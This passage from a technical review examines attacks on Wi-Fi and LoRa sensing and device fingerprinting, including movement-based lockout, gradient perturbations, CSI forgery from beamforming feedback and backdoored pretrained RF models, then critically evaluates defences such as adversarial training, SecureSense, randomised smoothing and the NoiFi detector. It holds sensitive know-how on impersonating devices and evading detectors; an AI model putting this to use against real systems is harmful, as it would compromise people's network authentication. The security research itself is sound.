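Locking out a device does not require an attacker to transmit an imitation of anything. In PhyFinAtt, people disturb the path while the receiver measures the hardware fingerprint. Their movement bends the phase curve too:

measured deviation = hardware deviation + deviation from movement.

In the earlier example, if movement contributes −6 degrees, the deviation changes from 4 degrees to −2 degrees. The receiver cannot separate the effect of movement from the original deviation, so the device no longer matches its stored fingerprint.

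One to three people walk back and forth across the line between the access point and the device. They stay near the first Fresnel zone, the region around the direct path where a body affects the signal most. The zone's radius at any point on the path is √(λd₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂)), where λ is the wavelength and d₁ and d₂ are the distances from that point to the access point and the device. At 2.4 GHz, the radius halfway between devices 4 metres apart is about 35 cm, so one person can fill the zone there.

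The fingerprint matters only when a device authenticates, so the attacker also generates traffic on the same channel until the network switches channels and the device has to reconnect. The walkers monitor the signal strength on their phones and slow down if it becomes too weak for ordinary communication.

Huang and colleagues tested 40 devices, including laptops, phones, smartwatches and access points, at seven positions in a student dormitory room. Their system accepts a device if its fingerprint correlates above 0.90 on average with the stored samples of any enrolled device. It rejected 3.42% of genuine fingerprints without an attack and 97.53% during one. The attack was about as effective on five other types of fingerprint, including ones based on oscillator errors and on signal strength.

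The experiment used real people, devices and signals, but the researchers calculated the login decisions afterwards from recorded fingerprints. The stored samples also came from an empty room. Even ordinary random walking lowered the average correlation to 0.92, just above the threshold, while the planned walking could lower it below 0.76. A system that also stored samples recorded while people moved around might reject fewer genuine devices, but it might accept more impostors.

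Huang and colleagues call the attack undetectable because communication continues. That may be true for the network's users, but anyone in the room could see people pacing between two devices, and the extra traffic competes with other networks on the same channels. The attack also can't be used for impersonation, because the walkers don't control what the altered fingerprint looks like.

### Gradient attacks on hardware fingerprints

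Ma and colleagues attacked networks that identify ten transmitters using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors and similar devices. The recordings came from real radios, but the researchers added the perturbations digitally to the spectrogram that the network receives.

An iterative gradient attack with full knowledge of a convolutional network cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −30 dB. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect. Impersonating a specific device was much harder. When the attack targeted device 7, the network assigned only 21.3% of packets to it at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB. The perturbation at −5 dB has about 300 times the energy of the one at −30 dB.

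Even these figures overstate the targeted attack's success, because they include the packets that device 7 really sent. If those are a tenth of the total and all keep their correct label, only about 13% of the other devices' packets passed as device 7 at −30 dB, and 68% at −25 dB. A perturbation strong enough to ruin identification can therefore still be too weak to impersonate a chosen device reliably.

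Ma and colleagues also tested universal perturbations. In the most demanding test, the attacker computed a perturbation from ten transmitters and used it, starting late, against a system that had a different network design and was trained on ten other transmitters. At −18 dB, it caused errors in 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% for noise.

The late start represents the time an attacker needs to detect a packet. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical symbols, each lasting about a millisecond at the settings used. The simulated attacker listens to two of them and takes up to another millisecond to start transmitting, which leaves about five symbols to alter. This delay would be too long for Wi-Fi, where the training fields that open a packet last 16 microseconds in total.

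Against ten devices, the universal attack's success rate levels off at 90%. At that point the network attributes every packet to the same device, so it is correct only for the tenth of packets which that device sent. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* equates the same success rate with random guessing among ten devices. Random guessing would let an attacker pass as any given device one time in ten, whereas a network that always gives the same answer lets every sender pass as one device, which the attacker has not chosen.

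According to Ma and colleagues, Restuccia and colleagues carried out a white-box attack on Wi-Fi signals and aircraft position broadcasts in 2020. Other studies used signals from a wired set-up or simulated fading channels. In one simulation, the system was only 61% accurate before the attack. Sagduyu and Erpek (2025) attacked a LoRa system that both identifies legitimate devices and detects rogue ones. This combination is the most relevant to impersonation, but the study tested only two devices of each kind.

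### Why copying a device over the air is harder

In Ma and colleagues' targeted tests, one enrolled device passes as another. An outside impostor has to use a transmitter that the system has never seen. Write D(s) for the waveform that leaves the genuine device when it sends the signal s, and H for its path to the receiver. If the attacker's transmitter distorts signals in its own way, A, and its path is G, the attacker needs a signal s′ for which

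G · A(s′) = H · D(s).

Adding a perturbation to a recording does not account for A or G. In a room, the attacker has to cancel both and imitate the target.

Some parts of this are easy, such as matching the target's oscillator frequency. If the target's oscillator runs two parts in a million fast at 868.1 MHz and the attacker's runs one part in a million slow, software can shift the attacker's signal up by 2,604 Hz. Amplifier distortion is harder to copy because it varies with the signal's moment-to-moment strength. The attacker also cannot observe D(s) cleanly, since the signal reaches the attacker's receiver by another path and picks up that receiver's flaws.

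A waveform generator trained to fool a fingerprinting network would have the same problem. It could learn which waveform the network accepts, but that waveform would still have to pass through A and G. Disguising a device is much simpler than copying one. Rotating the phase of each subcarrier, as in *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace*, hides a transmitter's identity without making it resemble any particular other device.

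### Rebuilding a chosen channel from Wi-Fi feedback

A channel fingerprint is easier to learn, because Wi-Fi devices broadcast much of it unencrypted. In *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) exploit the reports that help a router direct its signal. The router sends a test packet, and a laptop measures the CSI and sends back a compressed version. Another laptop nearby can record this feedback without changes to its hardware or firmware.

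If the receiving laptop has one antenna, the strength of the CSI follows directly:

|Hₘ| = σ|Vₘ|.

Here m indexes the router's antennas, V comes from the feedback and σ is the overall strength. CSI strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 give V = (0.8, 0.6) and σ = 1. Strengths of 1.6 and 1.2 give the same V but σ = 2, so the attacker estimates σ from the signal-to-noise ratio, which the laptop also reports. This ratio is averaged over all subcarriers, so the reconstruction is close but not exact.

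With two antennas at the laptop, many different channels fit the same feedback. Zhang and colleagues search for sets of signal paths that would produce that feedback, discard those with impossible strengths or delays, and refine the rest using the similarity between neighbouring antennas. The average success rate was 57% with the search alone, 65% after discarding impossible channels and 73% after refinement. These averages include attacks on secret keys that two devices derive from their shared channel.

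| Target | One antenna, one attempt | Two antennas, up to five attempts | Two antennas, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 95.48% | 76.06% | 93.03% |
| Person, by gait | 92.58% | 70.30% | 88.18% |

These success rates are for targeted attacks, so they are directly relevant to impersonation. Randomly generated CSI succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in five attempts, but it is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues set the authentication threshold to accept 5% of false samples. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an ordinary impostor would have a 23% chance of being accepted at least once in five attempts and a 64% chance in 20. The single-attempt results are therefore the most convincing.

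Each of the 18 routers in the device tests was in a different location, so the classifier could tell them apart by location without learning anything about the hardware. Feedback recorded on the first day still worked on the fifth, in a room where the equipment had not moved. The gait tests used five people, who each took 180 five-second walks. The attacker has to record the feedback while the genuine user is walking, so this is closer to replaying a person's walk than to imitating it. Longer recordings were harder to forge, with success falling to 50.1% when the attack had to cover 200 packets and to 35.0% with 500.

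The attacker still has to make the laptop measure the rebuilt CSI. Zhang and colleagues propose to do this with a software-defined radio, but their equipment list contains only routers and laptops. The success rates apparently come from giving the rebuilt CSI straight to the classifiers.

To transmit the forgery, an attacker would also have to correct for their own path to the receiver, G. One transmitting antenna cannot set the ratio between the signals at two receiving antennas, so matching arbitrary values at both requires at least two transmitting antennas and an accurate estimate of all four paths. Zhang and colleagues reconstruct mainly the strengths of the CSI, so a system that checks its phases might reject the forgery.

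### Backdoors in fingerprinting models

With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to reproduce the target's fingerprint, because the model has learned to accept a trigger instead. Zhao, Zhang, Mao and Wang present one such attack on device fingerprinting. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* describes the attack as using explainable AI and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, to decide where to put the trigger and what values to give it. Bi and colleagues also use explanations of a model, in their case to choose which radar frames to poison.

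*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* considers an attacker who never sees the victim's devices, data or labels. The attacker takes a public model that converts radio signals into general-purpose features, retrains it and republishes it as an improvement. The retrained model produces nearly the same features as the original for clean signals, but maps any signal containing one of eight noise patterns to a fixed set of features for that pattern. A classifier that the victim trains on these features inherits the backdoor.

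The researchers tested this on recorded signals from Wi-Fi and LoRa devices and added the triggers in software. On a Wi-Fi dataset with 130 devices, the backdoored models misidentified about 90% to 99% of triggered signals, depending on the model. Accuracy on signals without triggers usually changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest fall was about 5.5 points. In models without the backdoor, the same noise patterns lowered accuracy by less than 6 points.

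This is again stronger evidence for disruption than for impersonation. The attacker doesn't know the victim's labels, so can't choose in advance which device a trigger will lead to. Eight triggers can lead to at most eight of the 130 devices, and on the researchers' own LoRa dataset only about three to five of the eight led to different devices. An attacker who could try the triggers on the finished system might find one that gives access to a useful account, but could not count on reaching a particular account. In a real transmission, the noise pattern would also have to stay intact as it passed through the attacker's hardware and across the room.

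### False labels at enrolment

There is little evidence on label flipping in authentication. Han and colleagues name it as a threat to RF sensing in general, but the radar experiment by Singha and colleagues concerned gestures, and none of the authentication studies described here changes labels.

In authentication, a false label can enrol an impostor. If an impostor adds recordings of their own walk under Dan's name, the network may learn to accept both people as Dan, and the impostor can later pass as Dan without altering the signal. Singha and colleagues' neighbour vote might not catch this. It works when most similar recordings carry the true label, but an impostor who is not otherwise enrolled appears in the data only as "Dan", so the recordings most similar to each of theirs would carry the same false label.

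## Defences against altered signals

Some defences make the classifier harder to fool, some look for signs of tampering in its input, and others check the radio signal itself. A defence can stop every attack in one study and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, researchers assume that the attacker knows the defence, and they design a new attack against the whole defended system. Suppose a detector gives each input a suspicion score s and rejects inputs that score above 1. The attacker can then search for the perturbation δ that maximises

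J(x + δ, y) − w · s(x + δ),

where J is the classifier's error and w is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. One perturbation might raise the error by 5 with a score of 4, and another might raise it by 3 with a score of 0.5. With w = 0, the attacker picks the stronger perturbation and gets caught. With w = 1, the totals are 1 and 2.5, so the attacker picks the weaker one, which the detector accepts.

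If the defence only changes how the network is trained, the attacker needs no extra term but has to compute the perturbation on the defended network. Some defences just make the gradients uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though harmful perturbations still exist. A careful evaluation therefore also tries other kinds of attack and looks for warning signs, such as attacks doing less damage when the perturbation budget is larger.

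### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case error small:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the most harmful perturbation of each recording within the budget ε, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed recordings. Once the weights change, the old perturbations are out of date, so the attack has to run again.

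Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes run 100 attack steps from each of three starting points, so each recording can need about 300 gradient computations before one update of the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. Adversarial training also often reduces accuracy on clean recordings, which fell by 6 to 12 percentage points in Yin and colleagues' gesture tests.

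No practical attack finds the exact maximum, so the network learns to resist only the perturbations that the chosen attack finds within the chosen budget. *SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) trained one activity recognition network on clean recordings and copies with random noise. It averaged 33.1% accuracy against the one-step sign method, no better than an undefended network's 34.0%. Training on copies altered by the sign method instead raised this to 83.4% but lowered accuracy under random noise from 85.7% to 77.3%.

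These figures may be unreliable, because the order reversed when the researchers drew the attack strengths at random. The network trained on noise scored 84.1% against the sign method, and the one trained on the sign method scored 43.3%. The cause may be unstable training, which the researchers report as a problem, or mixed-up labels in one of the tables.

### SecureSense

SecureSense, the method that gives the paper its name, trains the network to give the same answer with and without an attack. For each recording, it makes one copy with random noise and another with a sign-method perturbation. The network returns a list of probabilities for each of the three versions, and training minimises

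J(x, y) + ⅓ Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where pᵢ is the list for version i, p̄ is the average of the three lists and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. Suppose there are only two activities, and the network gives "fall" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for the noisy copy and 0.1 for the attacked copy. The average is 0.6 and the second term is about 0.29. If the attacked copy also gets 0.8, the term drops to about 0.009.

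Training compares the network's output with the true label only for the original recording. The outputs for the altered copies have to agree with the output for the original, which Yang and colleagues found easier to train than matching every copy to the label. Training takes about three times as long as usual, but using the network takes no longer.

They recorded CSI strengths between two ordinary routers with three pairs of antennas. One dataset has 2,400 recordings of six activities, including falling, boxing and cleaning the floor, and the other has 720 recordings of 12 people walking. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ε in the units of the network's input. The combined attack adds random noise to a sign-method perturbation.

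| | No attack | Sign method, ε = 0.1 | Sign method, ε = 0.3 | Strongest combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, undefended | 96.6 | 35.6 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Activities, SecureSense | 98.1 | 98.5 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| People, undefended | 91.2 | 43.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| People, SecureSense | 95.8 | 89.0 | 62.6 | 60.6 |

SecureSense also did well when the attack altered only one of the three antennas. At ε = 0.3, it identified 82.4% of walkers, compared with 49.5% for the undefended network. Altering a single subcarrier had almost no effect on either. Defense-GAN, an existing defence that rebuilds each input with a generative network, did slightly better than SecureSense against the strongest sign-method attack on activity recognition, with 81.1% accuracy, but worse on average.

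SecureSense was tested only against the kinds of attack used in its training, or sums of them, and none took more than one gradient step. Under the weakest sign-method attack (ε = 0.05), accuracy on activities rose from 98.1% to 98.9%. A perfect attacker would never raise accuracy, since it could leave the recordings unchanged. The difference is only a few recordings, but it suggests that a single step does not find the worst perturbation. SecureSense therefore still needs a test against an iterative attack computed on its own weights. Yin and colleagues' network, also trained on the sign method, resisted that method, but DeepFool succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

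The undefended activity network scored an average of 37.0% under the combined attack and 34.0% under the sign method alone. The combination therefore did less harm than the sign method, although Yang and colleagues call it more harmful than its parts. Adding noise to the computed perturbation apparently weakened its effect.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds noise deliberately. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation of overall size less than

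R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so R is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28σ at p = 0.9 and 2.33σ at p = 0.99. The system can only estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It also has to run the network many times for each decision.

The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows, so this is the only defence here that needs no adaptive test within its radius. But the radius is small. For an input of 45,000 values, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each value gives noise with an overall size of about 10.6, while the certified radius at p = 0.99 is only 0.12. Beyond the radius, the smoothed classifier may or may not resist an attack. On one activity dataset, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report a certified accuracy of 82.1% but only 28.6% accuracy under a strong attack,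 so most of the attack's perturbations must have been larger than the certified radius.

A certificate also promises only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct.

The radius applies to the classifier's input and does not translate directly into a limit on what an attacker may transmit. The same transmission has a larger effect if the attacker moves closer, and preprocessing changes the size of that effect again. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes normalise each subcarrier by its usual variation, so if a quiet subcarrier has a standard deviation of 0.02, changing its CSI by 0.01 changes the input by 0.5, which is four times the radius in the example. To certify a room against a transmitter of a given power, the defender would need an upper limit on how much the path, the receiver and the preprocessing together can amplify its signal.

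### A detector that shuffles the noise

*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* retrains the sensing models on examples of its own attack, WiIntruder, with 500 samples for each application, setting and type of perturbation. This adds about forty minutes to training. A detector instead leaves the classifier as it is and tries to reject altered inputs.

Shahriar and colleagues designed their detector, NoiFi, to detect attacks it has not seen before. It relies on adversarial noise losing most of its effect when its values are shuffled. A perturbation works because each of its values pushes the classifier in the same harmful direction. With 45,000 values of size 0.01 and a gradient of size 0.001 at each, the pushes add up to 0.45. After shuffling, about half of the values push the opposite way, and the total is typically only about 0.002. Shuffling ordinary noise makes little difference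 because its values were not aligned with the gradient to begin with.

NoiFi needs a small set of trusted, clean recordings and full access to the classifier. It first estimates the noise in an input. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from clean recordings, rebuilds the input, and NoiFi subtracts the result from the original. It then shuffles this residue five times and passes the residue and the shuffled copies through the classifier, stopping before the last layer. Each comes out as a list of 512 features. The suspicion score is the average distance between the features of the residue and those of its shuffled copies:

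s = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(η) − F(ηᵢ)‖,

where η is the residue, ηᵢ are the N shuffled copies and F is the classifier without its last layer.

NoiFi compares each residue only with its own shuffled copies, so it needs no model of normal noise. NoiSec, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers, learned such a model from Gaussian noise. NoiFi still sets its threshold on clean recordings, so noise that scores higher in daily use than in those recordings would cause false alarms.

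The tests used UT-HAR, a dataset of seven human activities, and RoboFiSense, a dataset of robot arm movements. The table gives the share of attacks that NoiFi detected when its threshold was set to keep the false-alarm rate below 1%. In the black-box tests, the perturbations came from a surrogate model.

| | Sign method | Basic iterative | Projected gradient | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR, white-box | 45% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
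| UT-HAR, black-box | 45% | 90% | 84% | 100% |
| RoboFiSense, white-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoboFiSense, black-box | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |

The detector is weakest against the sign method on human-activity data. Shahriar and colleagues explain that the sign method is a weaker attack, whose perturbations sometimes lack adversarial properties. But it fooled the classifier 72% of the time in the white-box test, so at least 27 of every 100 attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, even if every detected attack was a successful one. MagNet, an older detector, caught 98% of these attacks but missed most of the others.

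NoiFi detected an average of 93% of attacks in the eight white-box tests, and NoiSec detected 81%. In the black-box tests, the averages were 89% and 77%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the average improvements of 97% and 147% stated in the paper.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain result. The main tests used harmless inputs made by shuffling the adversarial perturbations and adding them to clean recordings. This keeps the noise equally strong, so the detector cannot distinguish harmless inputs from attacks by strength alone. But NoiFi also tests inputs by shuffling them, and shuffling this noise a second time should change very little. Real interference may have a structure that shuffling destroys, which would make it look like an attack.

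Further tests with artificial noise partly address this. They measure how often an attacked input scores higher than a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Against the basic iterative attack, NoiFi reached 0.986 with scattered spikes as the harmless noise and 0.979 with short bursts, compared with 0.936 and 0.904 for NoiSec. A detector can reach a high value on this measure and still miss many attacks. On UT-HAR, NoiFi reached 0.960 against the white-box sign method but caught fewer than half of the attacks.

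Even a 1% rate adds up. A system that makes a decision every two seconds would raise 432 false alarms a day.

NoiFi takes about 10 milliseconds per input on a desktop computer with a graphics card. That is fast enough for activity recognition, but it would probably take longer on a home router.

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi against an adaptive attack on UT-HAR. The attacker maximised the classifier's error minus a weighted suspicion score, averaging over ten random shuffles at each of 100 steps. For each input, the attacker generated ten candidates and kept the least suspicious one that fooled the classifier. Fewer attacks fooled the classifier as the weight on avoiding detection rose. NoiFi still separated the successful ones from harmless inputs almost perfectly, which is better evidence than most defences for RF sensing have.

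A stronger attack may be possible than this one, which the paper calls the worst case. The attacker computes the suspicion score from the perturbation itself, whereas NoiFi computes it from the residue left by the autoencoder. An attacker who included the autoencoder in the search could look for perturbations that it reproduces as part of the real signal, which would leave little of the attack in the residue. The paper also excludes attacks without gradients as too slow for real-time use, but an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance. All the tests were digital, so they provide little evidence about forged reflections that resemble real movement.

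### Comparing antennas and receivers

Radio allows checks that a single image does not. An altered preamble from a single transmitting antenna multiplies the CSI at every receiving antenna by the same factor, so the ratio of the CSI at any two of them stays the same. A real hand would change this ratio because its reflection travels a different distance to each antenna. A program could therefore flag CSI whose strength fluctuates while the ratio stays constant.

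| Forged movement in a still room | Ratio between antennas | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered preamble, one transmitting antenna | Constant | Yes |
| Altered preamble, signals mixed across two transmitting antennas | Changes | No |
| Separate transmitter or relay | Changes | No |
| Recorded CSI edited at one of three antennas | Changes only where that antenna is involved | Probably, if the check compares all three |

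Routers already mix the signals of two transmitting antennas to steer a beam. If the second antenna's signal reaches the receivers with strengths 0.4 and 0.8, adding a quarter of it changes the CSI from 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.1 and 0.7, and the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.6. An attacker who knows about the check and controls such a router can therefore get past it.

When someone really is moving, the ratio changes anyway, so this check cannot rely on a constant ratio to reveal the attack. The defender would have to classify the movement from the ratio alone and compare the result with the usual classification. The check also cannot detect Liu and colleagues' bursts of traffic, which delete packets without altering the rest. A change in the router's transmitting power can cause a false alarm, because it also multiplies the CSI at every antenna by the same factor. There seems to be no published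 test of this check against adversarial attacks on RF sensing.

Receivers in different places can detect some altered signals that side-by-side antennas miss. Zhou and colleagues' relay produced nearly the same pattern of Doppler shifts at all six receivers, whereas a real gesture produces a different pattern at each. The gesture system still accepted the forgery, so six receivers are not enough unless the software checks whether their signals are consistent. In *Backward-Compatible Tag-Based PHY Authentication for Secure WLAN Sensing*, Zerrari, Bendaimi and Arslan (2026) cite earlier work in which several sensing devices cross-check their results, but object that this adds considerable complexity and cost.

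### Testing whether a change is plausible

Indoor channels vary smoothly from one subcarrier to the next. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe the correlation between subcarriers at frequencies f₁ and f₂ as

C = exp(−(2πτ|f₁ − f₂|)²),

where τ is how widely the echoes spread in time. With a spread of 50 nanoseconds, neighbouring Wi-Fi subcarriers (0.3125 MHz apart) have a correlation of 0.99, and subcarriers 5 MHz apart have one of 0.08. A detector could reject CSI in which neighbouring subcarriers differ sharply. It would catch a router that reverses the sign of every second subcarrier, but not a relay that imitates a person walking.

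Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use this rule to restrict attacks, not to detect them. Their experiment still resembles an adaptive test of a detector based on the rule, because the attacker has to produce plausible-looking perturbations. Against one small convolutional network, the restricted attack succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% without restrictions. A plausibility check would therefore make attacks harder but not stop them.

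### Secret and tagged preambles

Wi-Fi preambles are public, so outsiders know which signal the receiver expects. *Deceptive Jamming in WLAN Sensing* (Yildirim, Keskin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lets a jammer insert phantom objects into the results of Wi-Fi sensing. One defence is to keep the training values secret. If the value on a subcarrier is equally likely to be 1 or −1, an attacker who assumes it is 1 and transmits a signal meant to add 0.2 to the CSI will subtract 0.2 half of the time. The designed perturbation then becomes random noise, which can still disrupt sensing but is much harder to use to produce a chosen result.

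The Wi-Fi standard has included a similar defence since 2023 for measuring the distance between devices. Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today*, explain that the two devices use a shared key and a counter to generate a new random training signal for each measurement. On a 20 MHz channel, the signal contains 122 random values, each with 64 possibilities. In their simulation, an attacker who had received 80% of the signal still could not reliably recover those values.

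A secret preamble protects distance measurement better than it would protect activity recognition. To make a device seem closer, an attacker must predict part of the signal and send it before the real one arrives. A relay that forges a gesture only has to forward a slightly delayed copy of the signal, including the preamble. The preamble also gives no protection against a compromised router, which has the key.

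Antonijević and colleagues found few devices that support the secret training signal, and the development board they bought for the purpose did not support it. If a device also accepts unprotected measurements, an attacker can block the protected request and forge an unprotected one. On home networks that use the older WPA2 security, anyone who knows the Wi-Fi password and records a device joining the network can derive the keys.

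*An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) describes proposals to use protected or masked training signals in the Wi-Fi sensing standard, which was then under discussion. The proposals were meant to keep eavesdroppers from measuring the channel, so stopping forged signals would be a side benefit.

Zerrari and colleagues keep the preamble public, because a secret one would shut out older devices, and add a weak secret tag to some of its subcarriers. A shared key and a packet counter determine the tag's values and positions, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an old packet. The receiver estimates the channel from the untagged subcarriers and uses that to fill in the estimate for the tagged ones. It then removes the channel's effect and checks whether what remains matches the expected tag.

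In simulation, with 32 of 242 subcarriers tagged and a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the receiver recognised 86.6% of genuine packets at a threshold that let through 5% of forgeries. With the same settings, older receivers not designed for the tag had 0.52 dB more error in their channel estimates. The paper's summary reports this small increase alongside a 95% recognition rate, which came from different settings. Even at 86.6%, the receiver could still tell a genuine gesture of 200 packets from a forged one, because it would accept about 173 of the genuine packets and only about 10 of the forged ones.

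The simulated attacker knows everything about the scheme except the key, as a proper adaptive test requires, but sends only complete forged packets. Zerrari and colleagues leave signals that overlap with a genuine packet to future work, yet a separate transmitter like WiIntruder's adds its signal to a real packet that carries a valid tag. A relay forwards the valid tag, and a compromised router can produce one. The scheme would therefore stop impostors who send their own sensing packets, but probably not most of the over-the-air attacks that researchers have demonstrated on activity recognition.

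### Adding another sensor

An attack on Wi-Fi packets does not affect a millimetre-wave radar, so a disagreement between the two systems, such as a fall that only the radar detects, can expose the attack. The two systems should produce their outputs separately, because a single network trained on both signals may learn to rely mostly on one, which an attacker could then target.

An attacker who knows about the second sensor has to fool both sensors at once, with equipment for each. But if the system sounded an alarm only when both sensors agreed, a fall would be easier to hide, because fooling either one would be enough. Bi and colleagues proposed a camera or laser scanner as a defence against their radar backdoor, but did not test either.

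## A common benchmark, and what is known of deployed systems

Most of the studies so far chose their own network, recordings and perturbation size, so their success rates are hard to compare. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran the same attacks on five networks, using four public Wi-Fi CSI datasets for recognising activities and identifying people. The networks range from simple designs to large ones of the kinds used for sequences and images.

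NTU-Fi, one of the datasets, has only 936 training recordings of six activities for such networks to learn from, though each recording contains 171,000 values (500 packets × 114 subcarriers × 3 antennas).

The study covers white-box attacks, universal attacks and attacks transferred from one network to another. In all of them, the attacker can write to the network's input. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) ranges from −40 to −5 dB. An earlier version used three datasets and six networks, and the two versions conflict on some important points.

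### Making a perturbation resemble a channel

The researchers ran white-box and universal attacks in two forms. In the free form, the attacker can change any CSI value as long as the whole perturbation stays within the budget. In the constrained form, a procedure reshapes the perturbation so it varies roughly as an indoor channel does.

The procedure handles frequency first, multiplying the perturbation δ by a matrix C of the expected correlations between subcarriers, so the change on each subcarrier becomes a weighted sum of the changes on all of them. If the echoes are spread over 50 nanoseconds, a spike on one subcarrier becomes a hump that is still at about half its peak height eight subcarriers away. A pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 cancels almost completely, except near the edges of the channel.

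The procedure then averages each subcarrier's changes over neighbouring packets, with weights that follow a bell curve. This removes changes too fast for a moving body to cause.

To link the antennas, the procedure estimates the covariance matrix R of their CSI from clean recordings, factors it as R = LLᴴ, and multiplies the changes by L. For two antennas with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, changes of a and b become a and 0.8a + 0.6b. An attacker who wants changes of +1 and −1 therefore gets +1 and +0.2.

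The search also includes a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, for altered recordings that no longer resemble clean ones as a group. It relies on a similarity score that is 1 for two identical recordings and approaches 0 as they grow more different:

penalty = S(clean, clean) + S(altered, altered) − 2 S(clean, altered),

where S is the average similarity between recordings from the two groups. If all three averages are 0.6, the penalty is zero. If the similarity between clean and altered recordings drops to 0.4, the penalty is 0.4.

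Finally, the procedure scales the perturbation back up to the full budget. Smoothing therefore limits the attacker's control over the perturbation's shape without reducing its energy.

### What the constraints did to the attacks

The table shows average success rates against activity recognition, where any wrong label counts as a success.

| | NTU-Fi, free | NTU-Fi, constrained | CSI-Bench, free | CSI-Bench, constrained |
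|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Universal | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

The constraints halved the success rates on NTU-Fi and cut them by almost three quarters on CSI-Bench, but a constrained attack still succeeded about one time in four or five. The constraints also made the attacks slower to compute.

The white-box figures average over five networks and four budgets, and the largest budget has more than 3,000 times the energy of the smallest. These averages can obscure large differences between budgets. For example, success rates of 1%, 7%, 30% and 70% would average 27%. In the earlier version, white-box attacks at −10 dB on one activity dataset succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46 points. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 48 points, so most individual results must have been close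 to either 0% or 100%.

On NTU-Fi, the universal attack did better on average than the white-box attack. This could not happen in a fair comparison with a perfect search, because an attacker who can design a perturbation for each recording could always use the universal one. The two rows probably cover different perturbation budgets. In the earlier version, the universal attack used only −10 dB, while the white-box averages included much smaller perturbations.

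The constraints also had a far stronger effect in that version. On the NTU-Fi activity recordings, the constrained white-box attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time, compared with 27.1% in the latest version. The extra budget of −5 dB cannot explain the whole difference, because even if every attack at −5 dB had succeeded, the average would have risen only to about 25%. The choice of networks or the details of the search must therefore also matter a great deal.

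The earlier tests of universal perturbations show how much such details can matter. Without restrictions, these perturbations succeeded 48.3% of the time across the three datasets. Keeping the channel's correlations reduced this to 22.4%. Averaging the updates over batches of recordings, without keeping the correlations, reduced it to 31.7%, and doing both reduced it to 0.8%. Part of the drop comes from a weaker search, because a radio attacker doesn't have to average updates this way, although Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe both steps as adding realism.

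### Plausible perturbations and possible ones

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained attacks on recorded data greatly overestimate the danger of attacks over the air. However, they transmitted no signals, and their constraints test whether a perturbation looks like a natural channel, not whether an antenna could produce it. Their smoothing forbids changing one subcarrier without changing its neighbours, although a router can do this, as Li and colleagues showed with real radios.

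In other ways, the constraints are too lenient. Altering the preamble sent from one transmitting antenna leaves the ratio between the receiving antennas unchanged, but the procedure only requires the changes at those antennas to be correlated. The simulated white-box attacker also has the complete recording in advance and does not have to synchronise with the victim's packets. The success rates under these constraints are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a transmitter could achieve.

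In the published procedure, the filters run after every step of the attack, which may make the constraints stricter than intended. Two passes of a Gaussian filter are equivalent to one pass of a filter √2 times as wide, and 100 passes to one pass of a filter ten times as wide. In a 100-step attack, the earliest changes therefore end up far smoother than a single pass would leave them.

In one example from the earlier version, the unconstrained perturbation was concentrated in particular groups of subcarriers, while the constrained one looked like noise. This suggests that the constrained search may have moved away from the useful directions. A method that searched only smooth perturbations from the start might find more effective ones.

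Standardisation causes another difficulty. The researchers standardise CSI strengths separately for each subcarrier before the attacker alters them, so a change that is smooth in the standardised data may not be smooth in the actual CSI. For example, if two neighbouring subcarriers have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2, a change of 0.5 to both standardised values corresponds to changes of 0.01 and 0.1 in the actual CSI.

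### Are people harder to disguise than activities?

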